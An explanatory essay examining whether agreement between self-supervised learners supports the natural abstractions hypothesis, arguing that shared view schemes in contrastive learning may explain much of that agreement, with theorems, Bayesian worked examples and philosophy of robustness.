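# Designer-relative abstractions as a challenge to the natural abstractions hypothesis

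## Natural abstractions, and learning from paired views

The natural abstractions hypothesis is the claim that the world has low-dimensional summaries that many kinds of cognitive systems will come to use. A low-dimensional summary is a short description, perhaps a few numbers or a single category, used in place of a great deal of physical detail. If the hypothesis is right, people have concepts such as "tree" and "temperature" because the structure of the world makes them useful, and a quite different kind of mind would develop them too. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, care about the hypothesis because it bears on whether people can match an AI's concepts to their own.

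One challenge to the natural abstractions hypothesis starts from self-supervised learning, which trains neural networks without human labels. In a common form, designers choose a rule that decides which pairs of inputs the network should treat as the same thing, and what the network learns depends in part on that rule. Concepts that would change if the designers chose differently are designer-relative. Several AI systems might then agree because their designers made similar choices, and their agreement would be weaker evidence about the world than it appears.

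### The hypothesis and its parts

The hypothesis comes from John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) he split it into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information about it that matters far away. The second, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. The third, human-compatibility, is that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language. Wentworth regarded abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical matters. For convergence he hoped for theorems about which systems learn which abstractions in which environments, though he was not yet sure what those theorems should say.

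Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) point out in *Natural Abstractions* that a mouse running from a cat has no use for the movement of each hair on the cat, because noise washes out those small effects before they reach the mouse in any form it could predict. The cat's position and direction have steadier effects, so the mouse tracks them, and so would an animal or a machine with quite different goals. Wentworth gives a physical example, in which many perfectly elastic balls bounce around in a box. Their total energy, their number and the volume of the box stay fixed, while chaos amplifies any small uncertainty about where each ball is until nothing else about the starting state is useful. The quantities that remain useful are the ones in the ideal gas law.

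In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth described the world as a large graph of causes, in which one region affects another only through whatever lies between them. Two regions are "far away" from each other when influence has to cross many such layers, so the term is looser than physical distance. Later work formalised this picture as the natural latent, a variable that can be determined from each part of a system alone and that leaves the parts independent of each other once it is known.

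The challenge is mainly to the claim of convergence, so it matters how much agreement that claim requires. Chan, Lang and Jenner read it as allowing different systems to learn different subsets of one common set of abstractions. One system might track a gear's speed of rotation and another its temperature, while neither tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom inside it. They also require the common set to be roughly discrete. Otherwise one system could track speed, a second a weighted blend of speed and temperature, a third a slightly different blend, and so on along a continuum, so that each system had a useful summary that no other system shared.

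Wentworth's favourite argument for convergence is that a baby learns what "apple" means from one or two examples. There are so many possible rules for sorting images into apples and non-apples that brute-force learning would need something like two to the power of a million examples, as he estimated in the AXRP interview. The baby must therefore start with a strong prior sense of what kind of thing a word could name. But that prior sense could come from the world or from human biology, and the speed at which infants learn cannot show which, since all infants have human brains.

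The hypothesis appeals to alignment researchers because human values concern abstractions. People mostly care about things like trees, cars and other people, not quantum fields. Wentworth argued that telling an AI what people want becomes much simpler if a wide range of systems reliably learns the same high-level concepts and people can specify those concepts precisely. Researchers could also expect to find familiar concepts inside a neural network. If systems learn different concepts, an AI might interpret an instruction about "people" or "harm" using a concept that only resembles the intended one.

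Agreement between human and AI concepts can also be misleading. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay defending a weaker rival claim, gives the example of ordinary image classifiers, which agree with people about which photographs show apples until someone adds noise that a person can barely see and the classifier reports a toaster. The essay warns that an AI's concept of goodness might likewise match the human concept in everyday cases but diverge from it once a powerful system optimises hard for it. On this view, why the concepts agree matters as much as how closely they agree.

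*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a corresponding claim about neural networks. It proposes that networks with different training objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it computes from that input. In this account, a photograph X and a sentence Y are both projections of one world, Z. As networks learn from more data and more tasks, their representations of X and Y come to reflect Z and therefore resemble each other. The paper measures how similar two networks are by how far inputs that are close neighbours in one are also close neighbours in the other. By that measure, language models that predicted text better also matched vision models better on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To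 Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, objects that those captions and pictures contained very similar information by design. Huh and his colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis is limited because different sensors capture different things; touch, for example, conveys a shape but not its colour.

### Two crops of one photograph

Self-supervised learning gets its training signal from the data. For example, a program might start with a photograph of a dog on a lawn, cut out a random rectangle that happens to contain the head and forepaws, and shift its colours towards blue. It might then cut out a second rectangle, containing the dog's back and some grass, and remove most of the colour. Each result is a view of the photograph. Cropping and colour distortion are augmentations, or transformations that make a new view from an input.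 The two views form a positive pair, meaning that training pushes the network to represent them similarly.

Instead of using augmentation, an engineer can pair two video frames a fraction of a second apart, or two neighbouring patches of a satellite image. A view scheme is any rule for producing pairs, including augmentation.

Pulling positive pairs together cannot be the whole of training, because a useless solution satisfies it perfectly. A network that gives every image the same list of numbers has made the two views of the dog identical, along with the views of everything else. Researchers call this collapse, and every method of this kind needs some way to prevent it. A popular choice is to push apart the representations of views that come from different photographs. The InfoNCE loss does the pulling and the pushing in one expression:

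$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp\left(s(z, z^{+})/\tau\right)}{\exp\left(s(z, z^{+})/\tau\right) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\left(s(z, z_k^{-})/\tau\right)}
$$

Here $z$ is the representation of one view of the dog, $z^{+}$ is that of its partner, and $z_1^{-}$ to $z_K^{-}$ are those of $K$ views from other photographs. The function $s$ scores how similar two representations are, usually from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that the engineer sets; a smaller value makes the loss more sensitive to differences in similarity.

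The fraction is the probability the network gives to the right answer in a matching game, where it must pick out which of $K+1$ candidates comes from the same photograph as a given crop. The loss is small when that probability is close to one. Suppose there are three wrong candidates and the temperature is 0.5. A network that scores the true partner at 0.9 and each of the others at 0.1 gives the right answer a probability of about 0.62, for a loss of 0.47. A collapsed network scores all four at 1 and gives the right answer a probability of one quarter, for a loss of 1.39. Training therefore moves the network away from collapse. Some other methods drop the wrong candidates and penalise the network directly if its outputs hardly vary from one image to the next. Others keep only the pull in their loss and avoid collapse by having the network process the two views differently during training.

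To do well at this task, the network must find whatever the two crops have in common and other photographs lack. Without colour distortion, the exact tint of the lawn would often be enough, and the network could match crops while learning little about dogs. With strong distortion, the tint no longer identifies the matching crop, so the network has to rely on something else, such as fur or the shape of a leg. The same distortion would harm a network meant to sort ripe fruit from unripe, because it needs colour. Researchers have formalised this by dividing the latents, the unobserved variables behind an image, into content, which never changes between paired views, and style, which may. The loss alone doesn't determine which variables are content and which are style. That depends on the pairs, which someone has to choose.

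### When data can reveal a latent

Whether the choice of pairs matters in principle, or merely speeds up learning that would have reached the same place anyway, depends on what a learner could find out without pairs. Statisticians treat this as a question of identifiability. A latent is a variable that nobody observes directly but that helps to generate what people do observe, as the shape of the dog helps to generate the pixels. A statistical model is identifiable if different settings of its hidden parameters always produce different distributions of data:

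$$
P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \implies \theta_1 = \theta_2
$$

If two parameter settings produce exactly the same distribution of data, no learner can tell them apart, however much data it has. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates this with a simulated coin. The computer draws a hidden number from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives heads about 84 per cent of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. Someone who sees only the heads and tails can learn the ratio but not $\mu$ or $\sigma$ themselves.

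The same trouble affects the search for hidden causes, or latents. Suppose the measurements are weighted sums of several independent latents, each following a bell curve with the same spread. Anyone can then rotate the latents, replacing them with blends of one another, and adjust the weights to compensate, without changing the distribution of the measurements. As in the gear example, the data fit two blends of speed and temperature as well as they fit speed and temperature themselves. If the independent latents do not follow bell curves, a method called independent component analysis recovers them from weighted sums up to their order, sign and scale.

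The remedy fails for photographs, because lighting, pose and shape combine nonlinearly rather than as a weighted sum. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that if the function mixing the latents may take any form, there are always infinitely many solutions. These solutions differ in more than harmless ways such as order or scale, and *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) describes them as having "no trivial relation with each other".

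The construction behind the result goes back to the mathematician Georges Darmois in 1952, and a table of people's heights and weights can illustrate it. Take height as the first supposed latent. For the second, take each person's percentile for weight among people of the same height. At every height the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so a person's height carries no information about their percentile, and the two variables are independent. Together they also reproduce the table exactly, so they qualify as independent latents. But starting from weight and taking the percentile for height, or starting from a mixture such as body mass index, would give another independent pair that fits the data equally well. If the real causes were genes and diet, acting independently, the table would not be enough to identify them. Hyvärinen and colleagues add that one can transform the invented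 variables to follow any distribution, so even knowing the distribution of the true latents would not help.

The theorem is limited to the case where samples are separate and unordered and the mixing function can take any shape. Hyvarinen and Pajunen showed that, in two dimensions, one fairly strict condition on the mixing function (with some further assumptions) makes the solution unique up to a rotation. But the samples need extra information, and most of the progress since 1999 has come from finding out what kind is enough. In a time series, each latent must be independent of the others' past and future as well as their present, which rules out many false solutions. The extra information can also be an observed variable that shifts how the latents behave, such as which patient a brain recording came from. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018)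 gives a theorem for that case. If a network is trained to tell true pairings of data and extra variable from shuffled ones, its hidden units recover each latent up to a relabelling of its scale, given unlimited data and enough variation in the latents.

That training game is closely related to the one with the two crops, and a second view can replace the extra variable. A view scheme is therefore one way to supply what the samples lack. It adds information that individual photographs don't contain, namely which differences between two images to disregard. With video, part of this information comes from how objects persist from one moment to the next, although an engineer still chose to pair frames by time and how far apart to space them. With colour distortion, it comes from an engineer's judgement that a blue dog and a grey dog are the same dog.

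## The argument from shared design, and what agreement between learners can show

If ten engineers all train their networks to treat a blue dog and a grey dog as the same, the ten networks may learn to sort photographs mainly by shape. Someone comparing the networks might conclude that shape is a more natural way to divide up the world than colour, even though the engineers had given all ten the same rule.

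The argument from shared design turns this suspicion into a challenge to the claim of convergence. It combines points that several authors have made separately:

1. The view scheme decides which latents a learner recovers.
2. People choose the view scheme.
3. The learners that researchers have found to agree share a view scheme, or have near equivalents.
4. So shared design explains their agreement.

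Theorems about paired views support step 1 under particular assumptions. Step 2 is clearly true of colour distortion but less clearly true of video, where the persistence of objects is partly responsible. Step 3 is a factual claim about the models in published comparisons, and parts of it are false.

Even if the first three steps are true, step 4 may be false. Suppose two people describe a road accident in the same words, and both have read the same newspaper report. The report is enough to explain why they agree, but they may also have seen the accident.

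The argument's weak conclusion is that the agreement is no evidence for natural abstractions, much as a court might disregard the matching statements. Its strong conclusion is that the shared abstractions reflect convention rather than the world, which is like deciding that the accident never happened.

The four steps do not provide enough evidence for the strong conclusion. A network trained with colour distortion relies on legs and ears, while a fruit-sorting network trained without it keeps colour, but all of these properties are really present in the photographs. The two networks could have learned different parts of the common set of abstractions that Chan, Lang and Jenner describe. The strong conclusion would be more plausible if each view scheme led a network to learn a different useful blend of properties, like the blends of speed and temperature, and no blend were better founded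 than the others.

### Cameras, goals and pairing rules

Some critics of the natural abstractions hypothesis make a broader objection about any difference between two systems. Two systems might have the same goals and explore the same surroundings, one through a colour camera and the other through an otherwise identical black-and-white one. The first may form an abstraction for blue, while the second will not. Hardly anyone would count this against the hypothesis, because the cameras obviously explain the difference.

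Defenders can explain away other failures to agree in the same way. A person who has never encountered a laptop has no concept of one. A system with unlimited memory could list every case separately and never need a category. Different goals can also lead to different abstractions. In a simple game on a grid of pixels, two players with different scoring rules would find different regions of the grid worth distinguishing. But a defender who accepts all these explanations has added four conditions to the hypothesis. Systems will share abstractions if they have similar sensors, similar environments, similar physical constraints and selection pressures, and similar goals. Critics worry that each condition narrows the "wide variety" of systems in the original claim, until the hypothesis is only that identical systems agree.

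The worry is fair, but similarity comes in degrees, and the hypothesis would still have content if large differences in sensors or goals produced only small differences in abstractions. Testing that would require one measure of how much two goals differ and another of how much two sets of abstractions differ. Some systems can also overcome their starting conditions. People cannot see infrared light, but they have built thermal cameras and now have concepts for what the cameras show. A network in training cannot replace the pairs its engineer supplies in any comparable way.

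The example of the two cameras also helps separate designer-relativity from other kinds of dependence. Suppose both systems have a colour camera, but one is trained with strong colour distortion. That system still receives blue in every photograph of the sky, but the pairing rule makes it useless, so the system may end up treating colour much as the system with the black-and-white camera does. An engineer can check for this effect by changing only the rule and keeping the camera, photographs and architecture fixed.

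People also choose a network's camera, photographs and architecture, so in a loose sense all of its abstractions depend on design. The pairing rule deserves separate treatment because a rule about which inputs count as the same thing is already close to being an abstraction. A researcher who finds that abstraction in the trained network may only be recovering what the engineer put in, whereas a choice of camera seldom specifies so much of what the network will learn. The pairing rule is harder to separate from the network's goal than from these other choices. In contrastive training, the matching game with the two crops, the rule determines which matches are correct, so it is part of the goal.

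### Agreement from overlapping constraints

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) offer an alternative to the Platonic representation hypothesis that explains agreement between learners by what they have in common. In biology, an organism's Umwelt is the part of the world it can sense and act on. A bee's Umwelt includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but excludes red light. They propose that a neural network also has an Umwelt, which depends on its architecture, training data and learning objective, and that systems develop similar representations where their constraints overlap.

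On the Platonic account, all good learners are approaching a single best model of the world, so any difference between them should look like error. Bosch and colleagues instead expect the differences to be systematic, because each system has adapted to its own circumstances. For example, migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field, and many vision networks recognise objects by texture while people rely more on shape. A network that identifies dog breeds uses different image features from one that detects tumours, without being a worse model of the world.

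Such cases are evidence against the view that all differences are noise, but they don't explain why systems agree when they do. A believer in natural abstractions would also expect a bird with a magnetic sense to track things that people miss.

The published argument closest to step 3 is the paper's explanation of why artificial networks resemble each other and the human brain. The paper proposes that the networks in these studies "all inhabit a human-centric Umwelt". People took the training photographs, mostly of places where people live. For some networks, people also named the categories. For others, they adjusted the unsupervised training until it gave representations that suited human tasks. Common architectures also borrow ideas from human vision, such as processing an image in a hierarchy of stages. Bosch and colleagues infer that researchers have found one cluster of similar systems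 and don't yet know how far it extends. They recommend comparing networks with much less in common to find out.

That is a cautious version of the weak conclusion, and it does little to support the strong one. Many constraints are not conventions. For example, an animal that fails to notice solid obstacles will walk into them regardless of what anyone has agreed. Bosch and colleagues accept that echolocation, vision, touch and whiskers can all reveal a solid obstacle, and that all animals may share certain basic features. They would attribute any shared features to overlapping constraints rather than to general convergence on one best model. But if the overlap extends to every animal that moves about, it is hard to say how "solid obstacle" differs from a natural abstraction.

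### Independent routes to the same result

Scientists often trust a result more when they have reached it in several ways. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, described this as using multiple means of determination to "triangulate" on a phenomenon. The methods he grouped together as robustness analysis all aim to separate what is real from what is illusory. He emphasised that they also require the ways of reaching a result to be at least partly independent.

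The reason is arithmetical. Suppose each of $n$ methods has a probability $p_0$ of being misleading. If their failures are independent, the probability that all of them mislead at once is

$$
p_{\text{all}} = p_0^{\,n}
$$

If three methods each mislead 20 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all three will mislead together only 0.8 per cent of the time. But if one shared fault causes every failure, that probability stays at 20 per cent. Networks with the same view scheme could share a fault in this way, since a scheme that makes one of them favour shape will tend to do the same to the others.

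Scientists usually don't have fully independent evidence, however. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* gives the example of the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Brown first suspected that the cause was peculiar to that plant's pollen, which was unusually large and cylindrical, but pollen from other plants jiggled too. He then saw the same motion in powdered minerals, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. Most of these experiments used water and suspended the particles in similar ways, so a fault in one would have been a reason to doubt the rest. Scientists nonetheless treat them as diverse evidence, and later cited them to support the idea that molecules in the liquid cause the motion.

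Schupbach therefore defines diversity in terms of explanation. A new method adds support when it can distinguish the favoured explanation from a rival that has not yet been ruled out, as the minerals did for Brown. He develops a suggestion from his earlier paper *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, which drew on an older account that treats evidence as diverse when it eliminates competing hypotheses.

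If networks of different sizes agree, size is probably not the reason, and the same goes for networks trained on different photographs. But if all of them learned from cropped and recoloured pairs, the pairing rule could still explain the agreement, however many such networks the researchers add.

Biologists once faced a similar problem with the mesosome, a bag-shaped structure seen in early electron microscope images of bacteria. It appeared only when samples were prepared in certain ways, and biologists concluded that the preparation was creating it. More images of samples prepared in the original way would not have exposed the mistake, because they would have shown mesosomes too. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) observe that a result's failure to survive a change can be as valuable as its survival, and sometimes more so.

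Using different methods does not guarantee independence. Stegenga and Menon's *Robustness and Independent Evidence* distinguishes evidence that rests on different materials or assumptions from evidence that is probabilistically independent, and argues that different materials and assumptions are not enough to justify a robustness argument. For example, two laboratories might invent quite different view schemes but each keep only the version that scores best on the same object recognition test. Both surviving schemes would then tend to preserve whatever helps with that test.

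Philosophers also disagree about whether agreement among models counts as evidence in the same way as agreement among experiments. Corey Dethier argues that the same factors determine this in both cases, provided that the models vary appropriately. In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account when the agreement is between models. Trained networks fall between models and experiments, because engineers build them but they learn from recordings of the world. On any of these views, a comparison in which nothing relevant varies offers little support.

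### A worked example

Invented numbers make the difference between shared and varied designs easier to see. Let $W$ be the hypothesis that an abstraction is world-given, meaning that learners tend to find it whatever their view scheme. Let $D$ be the hypothesis that it is design-given, meaning that learners find it when their scheme favours it. If $A$ is the observation that two learners agree, Bayes' rule gives

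$$
\frac{P(W \mid A)}{P(D \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid W)}{P(A \mid D)} \times \frac{P(W)}{P(D)}
$$

The last fraction is the odds before comparing the learners, and here it is one to one. Suppose first that the two learners share a view scheme. They would probably agree under either hypothesis, so let the probability of agreement be 0.95 if the abstraction is world-given and 0.90 if it is design-given. Seeing them agree multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the probability that the abstraction is world-given from 50 to 51 per cent.

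Now suppose that the learners have quite different schemes. They should usually still agree on a world-given abstraction, but agree on a design-given one only by luck. Let the probabilities of agreement be 0.80 and 0.10, respectively. Agreement then multiplies the odds that the abstraction is world-given by eight.

| Invented example | Probability if world-given | Probability if design-given | Chance of world-given afterwards, from 50% |
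|---|---|---|---|
| Same scheme, learners agree | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| Same scheme, learners disagree | 0.05 | 0.10 | 33% |
| Different schemes, learners agree | 0.80 | 0.10 | 89% |
| Different schemes, learners disagree | 0.20 | 0.90 | 18% |

Adding more learners of the same sort doesn't make up for a lack of variety. Ten agreements under the shared scheme bring the probability to about 63 per cent, even if each counts as a separate piece of evidence, while one agreement between different schemes brings it to 89 per cent.

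In the shared case, the weak conclusion is nearly right, because the agreement is only very slight evidence for a natural abstraction. The agreement doesn't support the strong conclusion, since it makes a design-given abstraction slightly less likely, if anything. Establishing the strong conclusion requires the result in the bottom row of the table, where someone changes the scheme and the abstraction disappears.

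The example also simplifies by treating $W$ and $D$ as the only possibilities. An abstraction could be available in the world and still need a helpful scheme before a learner will pick it up, as seems to be true of shape and colour.

Even the 89 per cent would not measure how well a network represents reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, distinguish a modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, on which networks converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations, from an ambitious one, on which they recover the structure of reality itself. They argue that similarity between networks is not enough to support the ambitious reading, because it shows that two networks arrange their inputs alike but not what any internal state stands for. For example, a state that responds to dogs might also respond to horses in poor light,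 and the match between two networks cannot show whether that state means "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light".

Their objection would stand even if every network had a different design. The argument from shared design, however, also challenges the modest reading, because an engineer who makes the training pairs by cropping and recolouring is part of what generates the observations.

### How much design the learners share

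One augmentation recipe spread widely among methods that learn by comparing augmented images. SimCLR, a contrastive method that Google researchers published in 2020, augmented images mainly by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Facebook's MoCo v2 added SimCLR's blur to its own augmentations the same year. DeepMind's BYOL used SimCLR's augmentations with small changes, and Barlow Twins and DINO later largely followed BYOL, though DINO added extra small crops. These methods avoid collapse in different ways. BYOL, unlike SimCLR, does not push different photographs apart. So if a SimCLR network and a BYOL network agree, the pushing is probably not the reason, but the cropping and recolouring still could be.

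The evidence for the Platonic hypothesis draws heavily on contrastive learners. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks were more alike. Sixty of the models had learned contrastively, of which 49 shared one small architecture and one loss, and the other 11 shared a larger architecture. The training images for these 60 models varied much more, from photographs of objects and places to synthetic pictures. The comparison is therefore better at ruling out particular images as the cause of agreement than at ruling out the training method. The models probably shared a training recipe, but this isn't certain because their augmentations aren't described.

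The remaining models make step 3 harder to defend. They include masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in the missing pixels of partly hidden images. A masked autoencoder has no pairs of views to match and does not depend on colour distortion. Its designers still choose how much of the image to hide and what the network should predict, but they don't train it to treat two differently coloured dogs as the same. Large language models differ even more from the recipe, since they typically learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Huh and colleagues found that better language models were more similar to vision models, and these two kinds of model could not have shared an image augmentation.

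A defender of step 3 can rely on its second half, which allows for near equivalents of a shared scheme. Some of the vision models in that comparison learned to classify photographs, and a classifier treats any two photographs labelled "dog" as the same for the purpose of classification. Others were versions of CLIP, which learns by matching photographs to captions. In both cases people decided what belongs together, so the training has something in common with a view scheme. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP models resembled language models more closely than the other vision models did. We would expect this if shared supervision increases agreement, although the other vision models also showed some agreement with language models without learning from captions.

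For a masked autoencoder and a language model, the shared element must be broader, such as human photographs and human writing. Step 3 then becomes the claim about a human-centric Umwelt, and the explanation moves from the pairing rule to the data. An engineer can easily remove colour distortion from the pairing rule, but no engineer decided that millions of people would photograph dogs and write about them. People may do both because dogs are a distinct and noticeable part of the world, in which case the shared data would pass on a natural abstraction rather than replace one.

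The worked example can include uncertainty about whether two schemes are near equivalents. Suppose someone assigns a 50 per cent chance that two learners effectively share a scheme, whichever hypothesis is true. The probability of agreement is then halfway between the two cases, at 0.875 for a world-given abstraction and 0.50 for a design-given one. Agreement raises the probability that the abstraction is world-given from 50 to 64 per cent. This is well short of 89 per cent, but the increase is no longer negligible, so the weak conclusion loses force as the learners become less alike.

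In discussing the limits of their hypothesis, Huh and colleagues concede part of the challenge. They write that "researcher bias and collective preferences" have shaped how AI models develop. Designers often aim, openly or not, for systems that reason and perform as people do, and this could make representations converge on human-like ones even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Huh and colleagues add that a design may succeed partly because it suits the available hardware, which would also make models more alike, but for a reason unrelated to people's concepts or the structure of the world.

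This concession applies to more than any single augmentation recipe. If researchers keep the methods that perform well on tasks people care about, then they have selected masked prediction and contrastive learning by the same criterion, even though only contrastive learning needs matched views. Stegenga and Menon's distinction allows for this sort of hidden dependence. A better test would use learners for which human judgement is less of a guide. Bosch and colleagues suggest smell and echolocation, which few studies of this kind have explored, and the senses of other species.

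## How far the choice of views decides what a learner recovers

Comparing learners with very different view schemes is only informative if the scheme affects what a learner finds. Step 1 of the argument from shared design goes further and claims that the scheme decides which latents a learner recovers. The best support for this claim is a theorem in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021), which shows that it holds under idealised conditions. When the same researchers trained networks on images with known latents, the scheme had a large effect on what the networks recovered but did not fully determine it.

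### A theorem about content and style

In the theorem's model, every image has a list of latents, and a fixed function $f$ turns the list into pixels. For the photograph of the dog, the list might include the shape of the dog's body and the tint of the lawn. The augmentation divides the list into content $c$ and style $s$, so the two views in a positive pair are

$$
x = f(c, s), \qquad \tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})
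$$

In this model, recolouring the photograph amounts to photographing the same dog on a lawn of a different tint. A pair may differ in only some of the style variables. The latents may also depend on one another, which independent component analysis does not allow. For example, a dog's breed can be content and still influence its coat colour, which is style.

The network, or encoder, $g$ describes each image with as many numbers between 0 and 1 as there are content variables. Training minimises

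$$
\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2\right] - H(g(x))
$$

The first term is the average squared distance between the representations of two paired views. $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when the images' representations spread evenly over the available range, so subtracting it penalises collapse. InfoNCE makes nearly the same trade-off when the number of wrong candidates is very large, so von Kügelgen and colleagues offer the theorem to explain why contrastive methods such as SimCLR work. They leave open whether it extends to methods such as BYOL, which avoid collapse through the design of the network.

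According to the theorem, any smooth encoder that minimises this loss block-identifies the content. Its output contains all and only the information in the content variables, so $g(x) = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. For the guarantee to hold, the function $f$ must be smooth and smoothly reversible, so every latent can be recovered from an image. The latents must also vary continuously, with no gaps in their distribution. Every style variable must sometimes change, and when it does, its new value must be able to fall anywhere in some small range around the old one. The engineer must know how many content variables there are, and training must find the best possible encoder with unlimited data.

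The first part of the proof shows that some encoder does perfectly on both terms of the loss. It applies Darmois's construction, also used for the table of heights and weights, to the content variables in turn. The resulting percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are identical for paired views because they depend only on content. Any encoder that minimises the loss must therefore also do perfectly on both terms.

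Suppose that the output of such an encoder also depended on the tint of the lawn. Because the encoder is smooth, its output would steadily rise or fall over some narrow range of tints, and two views with different tints in that range would have different representations. By the assumption about style changes, such pairs have a probability above zero, so the average distance between paired views would also be above zero. That contradicts the perfect score, so the output must depend on content alone. The final step uses a result from Roland Zimmermann and colleagues to show that an encoder with evenly spread outputs must give different outputs for different content, so it keeps all of the content.

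Taking the percentiles in a different order would give a different encoder with the same perfect score. The theorem therefore determines what information a learner keeps, but not how it divides that information into variables. Two networks trained with the same view scheme could both retain a gear's speed and temperature, but mix the two differently in their variables.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that the choice of augmentation "implicitly determines the content-style partition". They advise choosing augmentations with particular care in areas such as medical imaging, where colour can matter as much as it does in sorting fruit.

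This strongly supports step 1. It gives little support to the strong conclusion, because in the model the engineer only selects among latents that helped produce the photograph.

### Two pairing rules for four images

A simple example is a world with four equally common images: a red cube, a blue cube, a red ball and a blue ball. Under a shape-sharing rule, the two views in a pair have the same shape, and the engineer redraws the color at random. Under a color-sharing rule, the engineer keeps the color and redraws the shape at random.

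The calculation is simplest with a close relative of InfoNCE that HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*:

$$
\mathcal{L}(g) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[g(x) \cdot g(x^{+})\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(g(x) \cdot g(x^{-})\right)^2\right]
$$

Here $x^{+}$ is the partner of $x$, and $x^{-}$ is a view drawn independently. The dot means multiplying the two representations entry by entry and adding the results. Shape is 1 for a cube and −1 for a ball, and hue is 1 for red and −1 for blue.

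Under the shape-sharing rule, a collapsed network that outputs 1 for every image has a loss of −1. If a network outputs 1 and the shape, its outputs for two images have a dot product of 2 when the shapes match and 0 otherwise. Positive pairs always match in shape and independent pairs match half the time, so its loss is −4 + 2, or −2. A network that outputs 1 and the hue has a loss of 0, which is worse than collapse, and one that outputs 1, the shape and the hue has a loss of −1. The best of these networks therefore outputs the shape but not the hue. Under the hue-sharing rule, the losses for shape and hue are swapped, so the best network outputs the hue but not the shape.

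In *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions*, Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison (2022) describe what such a network learns with a quantity they call the positive-pair kernel:

$$
K(x, x') = \frac{p_{+}(x, x')}{p(x)\,p(x')}
$$

The numerator is the probability of getting $x$ and $x'$ as a positive pair, and the denominator is the probability of getting them from two independent draws. Under the shape-sharing rule, a red cube and a blue cube form a pair with probability 1/8, compared with 1/16 for independent draws, so the kernel is 2. A cube and a ball never form a pair, so their kernel is 0.

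| Two images | Same shape, hue redrawn | Same hue, shape redrawn | Same shape, hue redrawn half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube and red cube | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Red cube and blue cube | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Red cube and red ball | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cube and blue ball | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Johnson and colleagues show that three common contrastive losses, including InfoNCE and the one above, have this kernel as their ideal solution, up to a scaling factor for InfoNCE. A perfectly trained network with enough outputs would therefore score the similarity of two images by their kernel value. HaoChen and colleagues had already proved for their own loss that the best representation consists of the leading eigenvectors of a matrix of pairing probabilities, up to a linear transformation. These eigenvectors are roughly the ways of scoring images that change least between paired views. In the four-image world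 with the shape-sharing rule, the representation keeps only two of them, a constant and the shape.

With a weaker distortion, what the network keeps depends on its number of outputs as well as on the rule. Suppose the engineer redraws the hue in only half of the pairs. Hue is still style, because it may change, but it now helps somewhat in matching views. A network with two outputs reaches its lowest loss, −2, by recording a constant and the shape. A network with four outputs can reach −2.5 by also recording hue at reduced strength.

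If the engineer changes nothing, each image forms a pair only with itself, and every way of sorting the images is invariant. A network with two outputs could group the images by shape or by hue, or it could put the red cube with the blue ball. All three groupings would have the same loss, so the network's architecture and the course of its training determine which one it learns.

Real augmentations may be closer to this extreme than they look. Johnson and colleagues cite an argument by Nikunj Saunshi and others that the usual augmentations hardly ever turn two different photographs into the same view. A huge number of functions, including useless ones, are then almost perfectly invariant, so the network's built-in tendencies must largely determine which functions it learns. In Johnson and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, where the augmentation kept a random sample of pixels,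 the networks matched the kernel's leading functions less well as the augmentation became weaker.

The kernel also depends on more than the augmentation. If $\bar{x}$ is an original photograph, the probability of a positive pair is

$$
p_{+}(x, x') = \sum_{\bar{x}} p(\bar{x})\, p(x \mid \bar{x})\, p(x' \mid \bar{x})
$$

An engineer chooses how photographs turn into views, but the frequency of each photograph, $p(\bar{x})$, depends partly on the world and partly on who took the photographs. These frequencies matter for categories such as "dog". No crop or colour distortion turns one dog into another, so no positive pair contains two different dogs. HaoChen and colleagues suggest that two very different French bulldogs are still connected by a chain of intermediate bulldogs, in which each image could share a view with the next. There are almost no such connections between cats and dogs.

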